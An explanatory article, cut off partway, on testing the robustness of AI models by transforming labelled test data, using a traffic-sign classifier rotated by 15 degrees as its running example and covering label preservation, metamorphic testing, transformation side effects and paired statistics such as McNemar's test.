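# Testing the robustness of AI models by transforming labelled data

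## What does it mean to test robustness by transforming labelled data?

Robustness testing by data transformation checks whether an AI model still gives the right answer when its input changes in a way that should not affect that answer. The tester takes examples that people have already labelled with the right answers, alters them all in one chosen way, such as rotating or darkening photographs, and runs the model again, keeping the same labels. If the model gets more of the altered examples wrong than the originals, the test has exposed a weakness. The method is appealing mainly because nobody has to collect or label new data.

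### A classifier of traffic signs

A traffic sign classifier, for example, receives a photograph of a sign and returns its type, such as stop, yield or speed limit 30. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a public dataset for this task, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. It contains 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs, cut from about ten hours of video filmed while driving. Each image has a label, the correct answer as a person recorded it, which here is one of 43 sign types.

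They split the images into three parts. Half are training data, which the learning algorithm uses to fit the model. A quarter are validation data, which developers use to compare candidate models and choose settings. The remaining quarter are test data, which developers use only to estimate how often the chosen model errs on new images. All images of one physical sign go into the same part, since otherwise the test data could contain near-copies of training images.

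Suppose that nearly all the signs in these pictures stand upright, as one would expect from a car on a level road. Some real signs lean, because a lorry has backed into the pole or the ground has shifted. To find out whether leaning signs confuse the classifier, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Run the trained classifier on the original test set, the 12,630 labelled test images as collected, and store every answer.
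2. Rotate each image by 15 degrees and copy its label across. The result is a transformed test set.
3. Run the same classifier, without any retraining, on the rotated copies.
4. Compare the two answers for each image, the upright one and the rotated one. This is a paired comparison.

Suppose the classifier is right on 12,500 of the originals and 11,600 of the rotated copies, so its accuracy falls from 99.0% to 91.8%. Both sets contain the same signs, photographed in the same weather with the same camera, so the fall is due to the rotation and not to harder signs in the second set.

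The test depends on the original label still being correct after the transformation. A 30 speed limit sign rotated by 15 degrees is still a 30 speed limit sign, so the rotation is a label-preserving transformation, which means it changes the input but not the correct answer.

### Robust to what?

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No test can cover "any circumstances", and in practice ISO/IEC asks for a narrower goal. Requiring a network to be robust to inputs unlike its training data is too vague, because the same network could fully meet the requirement or completely fail it depending on which inputs the tester picks. A test can determine whether a network meets a specific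 goal, such as "at least 97% correct when signs lean by 15 degrees".

The circumstances worth testing depend on the model's domain of use, which is the range of inputs and conditions its makers intend it to handle. This range is often wider than what the data covers. Stallkamp and colleagues filmed traffic signs in daylight in March, October and November, but a car sold to the public will also encounter signs at night and in July.

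In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) chose their tests for a traffic sign classifier by considering the conditions it would meet on the road. Light changes with the hour and the season, signs may be partly hidden, damaged or rotated, and the camera gets dirty and wears out. Their list of alterations therefore included image noise, rotation, blurring and changes of brightness. They also added stickers, because people in cities put them on signs.

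Many of these are confounding variations, properties of the input that do not determine the correct answer but may correlate with it in the data and so mislead the model. Motion blur in the German sign data is a plausible example. Stallkamp and colleagues point out that cars pass some types of sign, such as stop and yield, more slowly than others. Photographs of those signs may therefore be less blurred, and a model could learn to treat sharpness as a weak hint of "stop". That hint would fail when a car passed a stop sign quickly. Orientation in the running example is simpler. It hardly varies in the training data, so nothing has forced the model to distinguish what a sign looks like from what an upright sign looks like.

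The method's main restriction is that the tester has to specify the variation before the test begins. If a model does well on 12,630 rotated images, that is no evidence that it can handle stickers. ISO/IEC says of testing in general that the inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee how a system will perform.

Failures under one named variation can suggest the next one to try, which eases the restriction a little. Berghoff and colleagues examined which images their models got wrong, found problems with direct sunlight and very low brightness, and recommend using such findings to extend the list of tests. A person still has to notice the pattern and turn it into a new transformation. The alternatives to testing were also not obviously better. Mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs would be stronger evidence than any test, but Berghoff and colleagues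 judged in 2021 that the available proof methods did not scale to the large networks in practical use, and that even a simple rotation was hard to handle.

### Three uses of the same operation

The operation "rotate the picture and keep the label" has three uses in machine learning, which are easy to confuse because the code may be identical.

Applied to test data, it exposes a weakness. The model stays as it is and the tester learns something about it.

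Transforming training data, which developers call data augmentation, is meant to remove the weakness. The model trains on leaning signs with their correct labels, either as stored copies or, in online augmentation, with a new random rotation each time an image comes up. The same software can often transform both training and test data. *Augraphy* (Chee, Larson and Boarman, 2022) presents a program that makes clean document images look printed, faxed or scribbled on, for producing both varied training data and hard test data. Berghoff and colleagues trained their two sign classifiers with random rotations of up to 15 degrees either way, then tested them on rotated signs. Their rotation result therefore measures the weakness that remained after augmentation, and would give too optimistic a picture of a network trained without rotations.

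The third place is the finished system at run time. Here the software makes several transformed copies of each incoming photograph, runs the model on all of them and averages the predictions. Suppose a sign limiting speed to 30 arrives leaning by 15 degrees, and the model on its own gives a probability of 0.40 to "30" and 0.60 to "80". The software adds one copy turned back by 15 degrees, which is now upright, and another turned 15 degrees further, which leans by 30. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.97 on the upright copy and 0.20 on the one that leans most, the average over the three is about 0.52, and the system returns the right answer. (The numbers are again invented.)

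This kind of averaging, called test-time augmentation, hides the weakness but leaves the model as bad at leaning signs as before. The correct answer depends on one good copy outweighing two bad ones, and each photograph requires three runs of the model. That may be a sensible trade-off in a product, but test results are hard to interpret unless the report states whether averaging was on, because averaging makes the test measure the whole system rather than the model alone.

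### Metamorphic testing, or what to do without labels

Software engineers developed a closely related technique to solve a different problem. To test a program, they need a way to tell whether its output is correct, which they call a test oracle. Labels are one example. The oracle problem is that there is often no oracle, because nobody knows the right output or because finding it costs too much. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), a set of guidelines on testing AI-based systems, presents this as the main challenge.

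*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of two-way roads, each with a given length. In a large network, no person can easily confirm that the path the program returns is the shortest. But the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. So the tester runs the program again with the ends swapped, and if the two distances differ, the program has a bug. Chen and colleagues show a faulty program that returns a path of length 34 for a small network, which looks reasonable until the program is run in the other direction and gives a different distance. They too designed their tests around suspected errors, aiming each new test at a particular mistake that programs of that type commonly contain.

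A requirement that links the outputs of two or more runs is a metamorphic relation. Its general form is an implication: if the inputs stand in a certain relation, then the outputs must stand in a certain relation as well. For the sign classifier, write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to image *x* and *T*(*x*) for the same image rotated by 15 degrees. The metamorphic relation is

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*),

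and no label appears in it. With *y* as the label of *x*, the test on labelled data checks instead whether

*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*.

The two checks give the same result when the model got the original image right, because then *f*(*x*) = *y*, but they can differ when it got the original wrong. The table lists the possibilities for a sign whose true meaning is "30".

| Answer on the upright image | Answer on the rotated copy | Metamorphic relation | Verdict with the label |
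|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | holds | both right |
| 30 | 80 | broken | wrong after rotation |
| 80 | 30 | broken | wrong before rotation |
| 80 | 80 | holds | both wrong |
| 80 | 50 | broken | both wrong |

Without the label, a tester who sees one "30" and one "80" can tell that the answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The fourth row is worse, because a model that is consistently wrong passes the test. *Gimitest* (2026) describes metamorphic relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

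Models often give consistent but wrong answers, at least in language tasks. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using data with labelled original inputs. In roughly 27% of the tests, the metamorphic relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. The share ranged from 13% for judging the sentiment of a text to 57% for identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. The 57% figure is probably inflated, because several answers to such a question can be correct and the researchers kept only one as the label.

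In about another 11% of cases, the relation broke even though the original answer was right, so checking the original inputs against their labels would have found nothing wrong. The researchers read more than 900 broken relations by hand and judged about 62% to be genuine errors by the model. Many of the rest were false alarms, because the alteration had changed the meaning of the text or had changed too little when the relation required a different answer.

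Equality is the simplest relation a test can require between the outputs for the original and transformed inputs. *TigAug* (2025) uses two families of relations to test software that locates traffic lights in pictures. In the first, adding rain or a camera effect should leave the detected lights where they were. In the second, moving a light within the picture, or switching it from red to green, should change the output to match. A tester with labelled data can likewise compute the new label from the old one, so a transformed test set may contain computed labels as well as copied ones.

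Labels are better when they are available, because they support both checks, but metamorphic testing is easier to scale. Terragni (2026) observes in *From Untestable to Testable* that one relation, once defined, can be used to check potentially millions of automatically generated tests without labels. A carmaker with thousands of hours of unlabelled video could run the rotation check on every sign in it, then pay people to look only at the cases where the two answers disagree.

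### Origins

The two lines of work began separately in the 1990s. In handwriting recognition, researchers were short of examples. By the middle of the decade their neural networks needed more data than was available, and some of that data had to be set aside for testing. They began to make extra training examples by shifting, stretching or slanting existing images of characters while keeping the labels. Researchers in the field were already comparing methods on shared data, as LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) did in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, using a standard task of reading handwritten digits. Software testers could easily invent inputs but lacked the right answers to check the outputs against. Chen and colleagues published their proposal as a technical report, also in 1998. They complained that testers usually ignored any test the program had passed, when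 they could use it to create a harder one. The technique took a long time to reach language systems. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 onwards and found no paper before 2018 that set out metamorphic relations for testing them. By 2020, ISO/IEC's testing guidelines listed metamorphic testing as a separate method for AI-based systems.

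## When does the original label still hold after a transformation?

Whether a transformation preserves labels depends on the task as well as on the transformation itself. Write *y*(*x*) for the correct answer to an input *x*, and *t* for a transformation of any kind. A test with copied labels assumes that

*y*(*t*(*x*)) = *y*(*x*)

for every item in the set. This property is invariance. The equation resembles the metamorphic relation for the sign classifier, but it contains the correct answer instead of the model's answer, so it is a claim about the task. Running the model cannot confirm it. Somebody has to look at the pictures, or work out what the transformation does to them.

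Other labels change with the input, but predictably. The condition is then

*y*(*t*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*(*x*)),

where *r* is a known rule for updating the label. This is equivariance. A system that locates traffic signs, for example, returns a box around each sign, and when the picture turns, the box has to turn with it. Users of Deepchecks' *Robustness Report*, a software check for tests of this kind, therefore have to pass the image and its boxes through one and the same transformation. The library in Voxel51's *Augmenting Datasets with Albumentations*, a tutorial, does the same for segmentation masks, which mark every pixel of an object.

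Even a known rule for updating labels can give slightly wrong ones. Most detection datasets use boxes with horizontal and vertical sides. Suppose a round sign 100 pixels across exactly fills its box, and the tester rotates the image by 15 degrees. Software that rotates the box's four corners and draws a new upright box around them gets a square about 122 pixels wide, although the sign is still 100 pixels across. A perfect detector's box would fill only 67% of that square, and a scoring rule that requires the two boxes to share 75% of the area they cover together would count a miss. Rotating a mask of the sign's pixels and drawing the new box around the rotated mask avoids the problem.

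### How labels break

The German "keep right" sign is a blue disc with a white arrow pointing down and to the right. If the sign is rotated clockwise by 15 degrees, it still means keep right. At about 45 degrees, the arrow points straight down and the sign means neither keep right nor keep left. At 90 degrees, the arrow points down and to the left, which makes it a "keep left" sign. Whether rotation preserves a label therefore depends on the angle and the class. Mirroring turns each of the two signs into the other, but the tester can swap the labels as well.

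Whether the label still holds also depends on what it records. Mirroring a chest radiograph leaves "pneumonia" correct but makes "pneumonia in the left lung" wrong. The mirrored image also shows the heart on the other side of the chest, a rare condition that a radiologist would report. Mirrored lettering may have no correct reading. Changing the contrast can also make a label doubtful. Voxel51 gives an example in which higher contrast makes part of a healthy lung look opaque, which is how pneumonia usually appears.

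Voxel51's other example is a photo of a blue-throated macaw, which looks much like the blue-and-yellow macaw except for its head. If a crop cuts off the head, the picture could show either species. The original label is still true in a sense, because the bird is the same, but nobody could work it out from the picture. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) offers a more useful standard, which counts an input as valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. By that standard, the turned "keep right" sign is valid but needs a new label, and the cropped macaw picture is invalid.

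Any alteration, if strong enough, makes an input impossible to label. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured where people begin to fail. About 2,000 participants saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers had altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur and brightness, and scored each one for visible damage, from 0 for none up to 1. They looked for the lowest score at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, it was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on tiny images 32 pixels wide, so a limit found on one set of images does not carry over to another.

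Rotation was not among the eight transformations tested, and the damage score does not suit it, but a tester could repeat the experiment using the angle instead. The resulting limit would be cautious, because someone with ten seconds to look can probably recognise a car under heavier frost than someone with a fifth of a second. Labels beyond the limit may therefore still be correct.

### The 6 and the 9

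Handwritten digits show how much wrong labels can distort a test score. Suppose a test set contains each of the ten digits equally often, and the tester rotates every image by 180 degrees but keeps the original labels. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look much as before, and 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 look odd but are still recognisable to a good reader. But a 6 becomes a 9, and a 9 becomes a 6. A perfect reader answers "9" to every rotated 6, which is counted as wrong because the label is still 6, and the same happens with the 9s. The perfect reader therefore scores only 80%, with the other 20 points lost entirely to wrong labels.

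For an imperfect model the error is harder to subtract. Let *b* be the share of items with broken labels, *a* the model's accuracy on the remaining items, and *w* the share of broken items on which the model happens to give the old label. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *b*)*a* + *bw*.

With *b* = 0.2 and a measured accuracy of 60%, the accuracy on the sound items could be anything from 50% (if *w* = 1) to 75% (if *w* = 0). The test also rewards mistakes, since a model that calls a clear 9 a "6" gets credit for it. (In training data, the same broken labels would do their harm mainly to these two classes.)

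Swapping the labels of the 6s and 9s after a 180-degree rotation is right only if the task is to report what the picture looks like. If the system reads house numbers from photographs that may be upside down, the correct answer for number 6 is still 6, but the system can't distinguish an upside-down 6 from a 9 by the digit alone. Makers of billiard balls underline the 6 and the 9 for this reason. Leaving both digits out of the test is arguably safest, though it removes a fifth of the data.

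### Images with two readings

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, built a benchmark from such cases. ROTOUTBENCH pairs each original image with the same image turned by 180 degrees, and each version has its own answer. For 68 pairs, they collected drawings, icons and lettering from the web whose meaning changes upside down. Two annotators reviewed every pair, and the researchers removed those without a stable second reading. The other 342 pairs are pictures of short strings made from 6, 9, b, d, p and q. A rule computes the new label for these, much as templates can for text, by replacing each character with its upside-down counterpart and reversing the order, so "bp6" becomes "9dq".

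The researchers tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, under three conditions. In the first, the model read the original image. In the second, it read the turned image. In the third, it saw only the original and had to predict what the turned image would read.

Turning the images of strings upside down made almost no difference to how well the models read them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% correctly either way up, and no model's accuracy fell by more than about one percentage point. Copying the original labels to the upside-down images would have hidden this, because only a few strings, such as "69", read the same both ways up (six of the 36 two-character strings and probably about three of the 100 four-character ones). With copied labels, a perfect reader would score about 3%, so a model that reads rotated text almost flawlessly would appear to fail.

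However, the best model correctly predicted only 6.1% of the turned strings, and most predicted about 2% or less, which a model could get by repeating the string it was given. Typing the strings as text instead of showing pictures did not help. Larger models may do better than these fairly small ones, but the result is a reason to have a fixed rule or a person recompute the labels for a test, rather than a model of this kind.

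The results on the web images are harder to interpret. Accuracy was between 56% and 75% on the originals and between 41% and 59% on the rotated versions, although people had checked both sets of answers. The drop could reflect a weakness with rotated images, but the rotated picture also shows something different, which may be harder to name. Updating the label keeps the answer key correct without ensuring that the two versions are equally difficult.

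### What else changes when an image rotates

Even when every label still holds after a rotation, accuracy may drop for reasons other than the new orientation. Rotating a square photograph by 15 degrees inside its frame cuts off about 10% of the picture at the corners and leaves blank triangles of the same total area, which software usually fills with black. The new pixels also fall between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate, typically by averaging neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine detail. A photograph of a sign that really leans has no black triangles because the camera fills those corners with real surroundings, as *TSS* (2020), a paper on proving robustness mathematically, points out.

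Many reports do not separate the effects of different transformations. In Deepchecks' example run, the software shifts, rescales and rotates handwritten digits together, and the model's precision (the share of its predictions of a given class that are correct) falls from about 0.99 to 0.81. Readers can't tell from these figures how much of the drop is due to rotation.

Side effects of this kind can dominate a result. In *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* (ICML 2022), Marcu and Prügel-Bennett examined a test that cuts each image into squares and shuffles them. People who use this test assume that if a network's accuracy falls, it must have relied on overall shape. But on small photographs in ten classes, five separately trained networks all tended to mislabel the shuffled images as "truck", apparently because shuffling creates strong horizontal and vertical edges, which are typical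 of trucks.

The researchers also compared two networks that relied on shape about equally, scoring 10.6% and 10.4% on an independent measure. On shuffled images, the networks scored 13.5% and 34.5%. Covering part of the picture with a rectangle caused similar problems. Scores changed when the researchers replaced black rectangles with pieces of other photographs. The errors moved to boats when they removed trucks from the data and retrained.

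They did not test rotation, and black corners may well do less harm than shuffling. But their diagnosis is easy to apply to rotation. The tester counts the wrong answers by predicted class, before and after rotating the images. If rotation makes the model more likely to predict one particular class for signs of every type, the corners or the blur may resemble that class.

The tester can measure the side effects more directly with control copies. In both the upright and rotated copies, the tester can black out everything outside the largest centred circle that fits in the frame, as *TSS* does, so that both show the same part of the scene inside the same black border. Cropping both copies to a rectangle with no blank corners also works, but at 15 degrees it discards a third of a square picture.

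To check whether blur is causing a model's failures on rotated images, the tester can rotate an image and then rotate it back. *Improving digital signal interpolation* (2011) used a similar check: it rotated and shrank a drawn pattern, reversed both steps, and treated any remaining difference as interpolation error. A harsher version turns a sign through 360 degrees in 24 steps of 15 degrees. The sign ends upright, so its orientation can't explain a wrong answer. If the model still answers correctly, blur is an unlikely cause of its failures at 15 degrees. If it fails, the test is inconclusive, because the image has been interpolated 24 times instead of once. Rotating the image by 15 degrees and back interpolates it only twice.

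Here is how the controls might come out for the sign classifier, with invented numbers:

| Copy of each sign | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Upright, untouched | 99.0% |
| Upright, circular mask | 98.4% |
| Turned 15 degrees and back, circular mask | 97.6% |
| Turned 15 degrees, circular mask | 92.0% |

The mask accounts for 0.6 points of the drop, and two rounds of interpolation account for another 0.8. At least 5.6 points remain unexplained, and the most likely remaining cause is that the signs lean. The effects may not add up exactly, because a blurred sign may be harder to read when it also leans.

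Tests also need to vary how the software fills the corners. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues compared black corners with corners filled by reflecting the image at its border. Networks trained with one kind lost significant accuracy when tested with the other. They also placed images on a larger black canvas before rotating them, so nothing left the frame. Accuracy still fell, and *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) cites this as evidence that losing the edges did not cause the drop. The choice of interpolation can also matter. In *Training or Architecture?* (2021), networks trained against difficult rotations made by averaging neighbouring pixels remained vulnerable to rotations that copied the nearest pixel.

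Some traces of a transformation are invisible to people. In *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, Woehrer (2026) trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated, and cropped away the blank corners that would have revealed the angle. But JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid that rotates with the picture. When Woehrer saved the test images again after rotation, an upright grid largely overwrote the old one, and one network's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees. A sign classifier trained on rotated copies could conceivably use the grid to correct for the angle, and would then seem more robust in the test than it is on the road. Saving every copy again, rotated or not, is an easy precaution.

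### Asking people about a sample

Relabelling all 12,630 rotated signs would defeat the purpose of the method. The tester can instead show people a random sample without the old labels and ask what they see. The choices should include "cannot tell". If the answer differs from the copied label, or nobody can tell what the sign is, the label no longer holds.

A larger sample puts a tighter limit on how many broken labels could have gone unnoticed. If a share *p* of all items is broken, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if people find no broken label among 100 items, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate in the whole set is below about 3%. The limit is 1% for 300 items and 0.1% for 3,000. In the running example, accuracy fell by 7.2 points. If a sample of 300 contained no broken labels, then broken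 labels would probably account for no more than one point of that drop.

*DILLEMA* (2025) uses generative models to alter photographs. People checked 300 altered images and found one that no longer matched its original label. The observed rate is 0.3%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.6%. In the same project, people also judged whether pedestrians were still present in altered driving scenes, but there were only 13 usable answers. Two of them were negative, so the true failure rate could be as high as 41%.

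In *DILLEMA*'s driving check and in Riccio and Tonella's study, the researchers discarded pictures on which people disagreed. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but it probably makes the labels look more reliable than they are, because people disagree most about pictures that are hard to read. When estimating how many labels are broken, it seems better to count the labels on these pictures as broken, or at least to report them separately.

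Even when the overall rate of broken labels is low, the rate can be high among the failures, which are the items that testers study. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are broken, and the model errs on 1% of the other items but classifies the ones with broken labels correctly. The test then produces 99 real failures and 100 false ones. Searching for images that a model gets wrong makes this problem much worse. Riccio and Tonella studied five tools that do this. On photographs of house numbers, an average of only 38% of the images that people considered valid had kept their labels. One tool's images all passed two automatic checks of plausibility, yet only 9% of the valid ones had kept their labels. Most were convincing house numbers, but no longer showed the digit 5 that the tool had started from. It is therefore worth checking a second sample, drawn from the failures alone.

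Sometimes only an expert can tell whether a label still holds. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that inspects power lines for defects. The company had used a generative model to add rain, fog and snow to its photographs. Two trained labellers could reject distorted or unnatural pictures, but they could not judge whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked, so the company's specialists reviewed the rest. Only 54% of the pictures passed both stages. To save effort, Ghobari and colleagues trained a small classifier to compare each altered picture with its original and refer only the doubtful cases to a person. It sorted valid from invalid pictures with 96% accuracy while people checked about a fifth of them. On a public set of small photographs, people had to check almost half to reach the same accuracy.

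## Why can a transformed test set reveal weaknesses that the original hides?

A model that misreads leaning signs also misreads them in the original test set, but the results may not reveal this. The original test has low sensitivity, meaning a low probability of detecting a weakness of a given size when the model has it. (Some standards use "sensitivity" for a property of the model instead.) Transforming the data raises sensitivity by making a rare condition common and by letting the tester compare results on each item before and after the transformation. A tester could get the same precision by collecting far more data, but more data of the original kind would not break a link between the confounding variation and the label, as transformation can.

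### Rare conditions become common

Take a test set of 2,000 traffic signs, 40 of which happen to lean. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 95% on upright signs and 90% on leaning ones, so that leaning doubles its error rate. Its expected accuracy on the whole set is

(1,960 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.90) / 2,000 = 94.9%.

That is 0.1 points less than if leaning did no harm, and nobody would notice it.

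A tester who already suspects that the model does worse on leaning signs can score those 40 images separately, if someone has recorded which they are. But 40 images are too few to reliably detect the 5-point gap the tester is looking for. The standard error of an accuracy (the typical size of its sampling error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true accuracy and *n* is the number of independent images. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/40), or 4.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 9 points.

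On average, the classifier makes four errors on the 40 leaning signs, compared with two on 40 upright ones. But there is a 22% chance that it makes two or fewer errors on the leaning signs and seems to have no problem. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the tester would detect the weakness only about one time in five.

Collecting more photographs is a slow way to improve on this. The tester needs about 285 leaning signs to detect the gap four times out of five. If 2% of signs lean, that means photographing and labelling about 14,300 signs. Rotating the existing images provides 2,000 leaning signs at once.

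### Each image as its own control

Suppose the tester rotates all 2,000 images and runs the classifier again. (The 40 that already leaned end up at other angles, but they are too few to matter.) With invented counts, the results might be:

| | Right on the rotated copy | Wrong on the rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 1,778 | 120 |
| Wrong on the original | 20 | 82 |

Accuracy falls from 94.9% to 89.9%. To find the standard error of this drop, give each image a difference *d*, which is 1 if the classifier lost the right answer after rotation, −1 if it gained it, and 0 otherwise. The mean of *d* is the drop in accuracy:

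(120 − 20) / 2,000 = 0.05.

The square of *d* is 1 for the 140 images that changed between right and wrong, and 0 for the rest. The variance of *d* is therefore

140 / 2,000 − 0.05² = 0.0675,

and the standard error of the mean is √(0.0675/2,000), or 0.58 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 3.9 to 6.1 points.

If the tester had compared 2,000 upright signs with 2,000 different leaning signs, the standard error would have been

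√((0.949 × 0.051 + 0.899 × 0.101) / 2,000),

or 0.83 points. With two separate samples, one may by chance contain more signs that are small, dirty or half hidden, which shifts the difference between the two accuracies. Pairing rules this out.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing for comparing two language models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for one model on two versions of an image. If *A* and *B* are the scores on the two versions, then

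Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The more the two scores go together, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. In the example, the correlation is 0.54 and pairing removes about half of the variance. When *A* and *B* have equal variances, the share removed is simply the correlation. (Miller's own worked example has a correlation of 0.5 and gives the reduction as a third, but by this formula it should be a half.)

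The same figures show how many labelled images each design needs to detect a 5-point drop four times out of five:

| Design | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| Score the signs that happen to lean (2% of all signs) | about 14,300 |
| Compare upright signs with rotated copies of other signs | about 870 |
| Compare each sign with its own rotated copy | about 210 |

Most of the saving comes from making leaning signs common. Pairing each image with its rotated version matters more when the drop in accuracy is small. Suppose each set has 2,000 images and rotation lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points, with 50 signs going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Comparing two separate samples would detect this drop about 52% of the time, and a paired comparison would detect it about 95% of the time.

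McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a paired difference could be due to chance. If rotation makes no difference to accuracy overall, an image that changes between right and wrong is as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The test compares the two counts:

*z* = (120 − 20) / √(120 + 20) = 8.5.

Chance alone would produce a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 8.5 rules out chance for practical purposes. The formula does not use the 1,860 images that the model got right both times or wrong both times, so even a large test set can give weak evidence if the model's result changes on few images.

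When few outcomes change, the choice among versions of the test can determine whether the result is statistically significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives an example of 161 patients, of whom 16 improved after a treatment and 6 got worse. The formula above gives a *p*-value of 0.033, which is significant at the usual 5% level, but an exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 0.053, which is not.

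They compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version was much too conservative. The simple formula's false alarm rate exceeded the 5% limit in 29% of scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided *p*-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it detected real differences almost as often as the simple formula. It seems a sensible default for a transformed set of a few hundred images.

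Pairing also assumes that the transformation is the only difference between the two runs. That is true of an ordinary image classifier, which always gives the same answer for the same image, but a language model that picks its words at random may change its answer even when the input stays the same. Miller proposes running each question several times and using the average score.

### Why ten copies are not ten times the data

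The tester could also rotate each sign to ten angles, which would produce 20,000 images. But the ten copies of a muddy sign are all muddy, so a classifier that fails on one of them will probably fail on several others.

The loss of information is easy to calculate. Let each score have variance *σ*², and let the scores of two copies of the same sign have correlation *r*. The average over *K* copies then has variance *σ*²(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*, and averaging over *n* different signs divides this by *n*. A set of *N* independent images would give a variance of *σ*²/*N*. Setting the two equal gives

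*N* = *nK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*).

For 2,000 signs, ten copies of each and *r* = 0.6, *N* is about 3,100. A hundred copies of each would raise *N* only to about 3,300, and more copies could never raise it above *n*/*r*, which is 3,333.

Medical researchers use this formula for patients who share a clinic. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, measured 112 characteristics of patients from 73 practices and found a median correlation of 0.0185. If copies of a sign were this weakly correlated, 20,000 of them would be equivalent to about 17,100 independent images. But copies of one photograph are likely to be much more alike than patients who share a clinic.

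Translated test questions are a closer comparison because, like transformed copies, they should keep the same answer as the original. Miller analysed results on MGSM, a test of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the versions of each problem gave 1.62. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

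To calculate the error correctly, the tester can average *d* over the ten copies of each sign and apply the paired formula to the 2,000 averages. The extra copies still help the tester find which angles cause trouble.

The German traffic sign data have the same problem with or without rotation. The benchmark has about 30 images of each physical sign, so its 12,630 test images probably show only about 400 signs. A careful tester would group the results by physical sign.

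### Breaking the link with the label

In the examples so far, a large enough original test set would reveal the weakness. This is no longer true when the confounding variation is correlated with the label.

Suppose half of the 2,000 signs show "30" and half show "80". The "30" signs stand in narrow streets, where lorries bump into them, so 38 of the 40 leaning signs show "30". Suppose also that the classifier has learned to answer "30" whenever a sign leans, an extreme case that keeps the arithmetic simple. It gets 38 of the 40 leaning signs right, which is 95%, the same as on upright signs. A test set a hundred times larger, collected in the same streets, would give the same result. But when the tester rotates every sign, the classifier answers "30" every time and its accuracy falls to 50%.

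*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) describes this problem in terms of cause and effect. In its example of photographs of cows and camels, a hidden common cause, such as the country where the picture was taken, affects both the animal and the landscape. Pictures from Switzerland tend to show cows on green pasture. The landscape therefore helps to predict the animal, although neither causes the other. A model that relies on the landscape may fail on a cow in a desert. In the traffic sign example, the type of street is the common cause, because it affects both the speed limit and the number of bent poles.

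In principle, the way to break such a link is an intervention, which means changing one of the variables from outside. Somebody could take cows to the desert, or bend poles at random whatever the sign says. Ilse and colleagues argue that transforming the finished picture can stand in for this. Let *h*ᵧ be the features that the label determines, such as shape, and *h*_d the features that the setting determines, such as colour or orientation. The image is *f*(*h*_d, *h*ᵧ), where *f* is the process that produces it. A transformation *t* simulates an intervention if

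*t*(*f*(*h*_d, *h*ᵧ)) = *f*(do(*h*_d), *h*ᵧ),

where do(*h*_d) means that someone sets *h*_d from outside, for example by drawing an angle at random. In other words, editing the photograph has to give the same picture as changing the scene and then photographing it.

Rotating a photograph of a sign closely approximates what a tilted camera would capture, apart from the corners and the blur. It approximates a sign on a bent pole less well, because the houses behind a real leaning sign remain upright. The difference should be small when the sign nearly fills the picture.

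An experiment by Ilse and colleagues, who were studying training data, shows why the original test data can mislead. They labelled handwritten digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then reversed a quarter of the labels, so shape alone could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. In the test data, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

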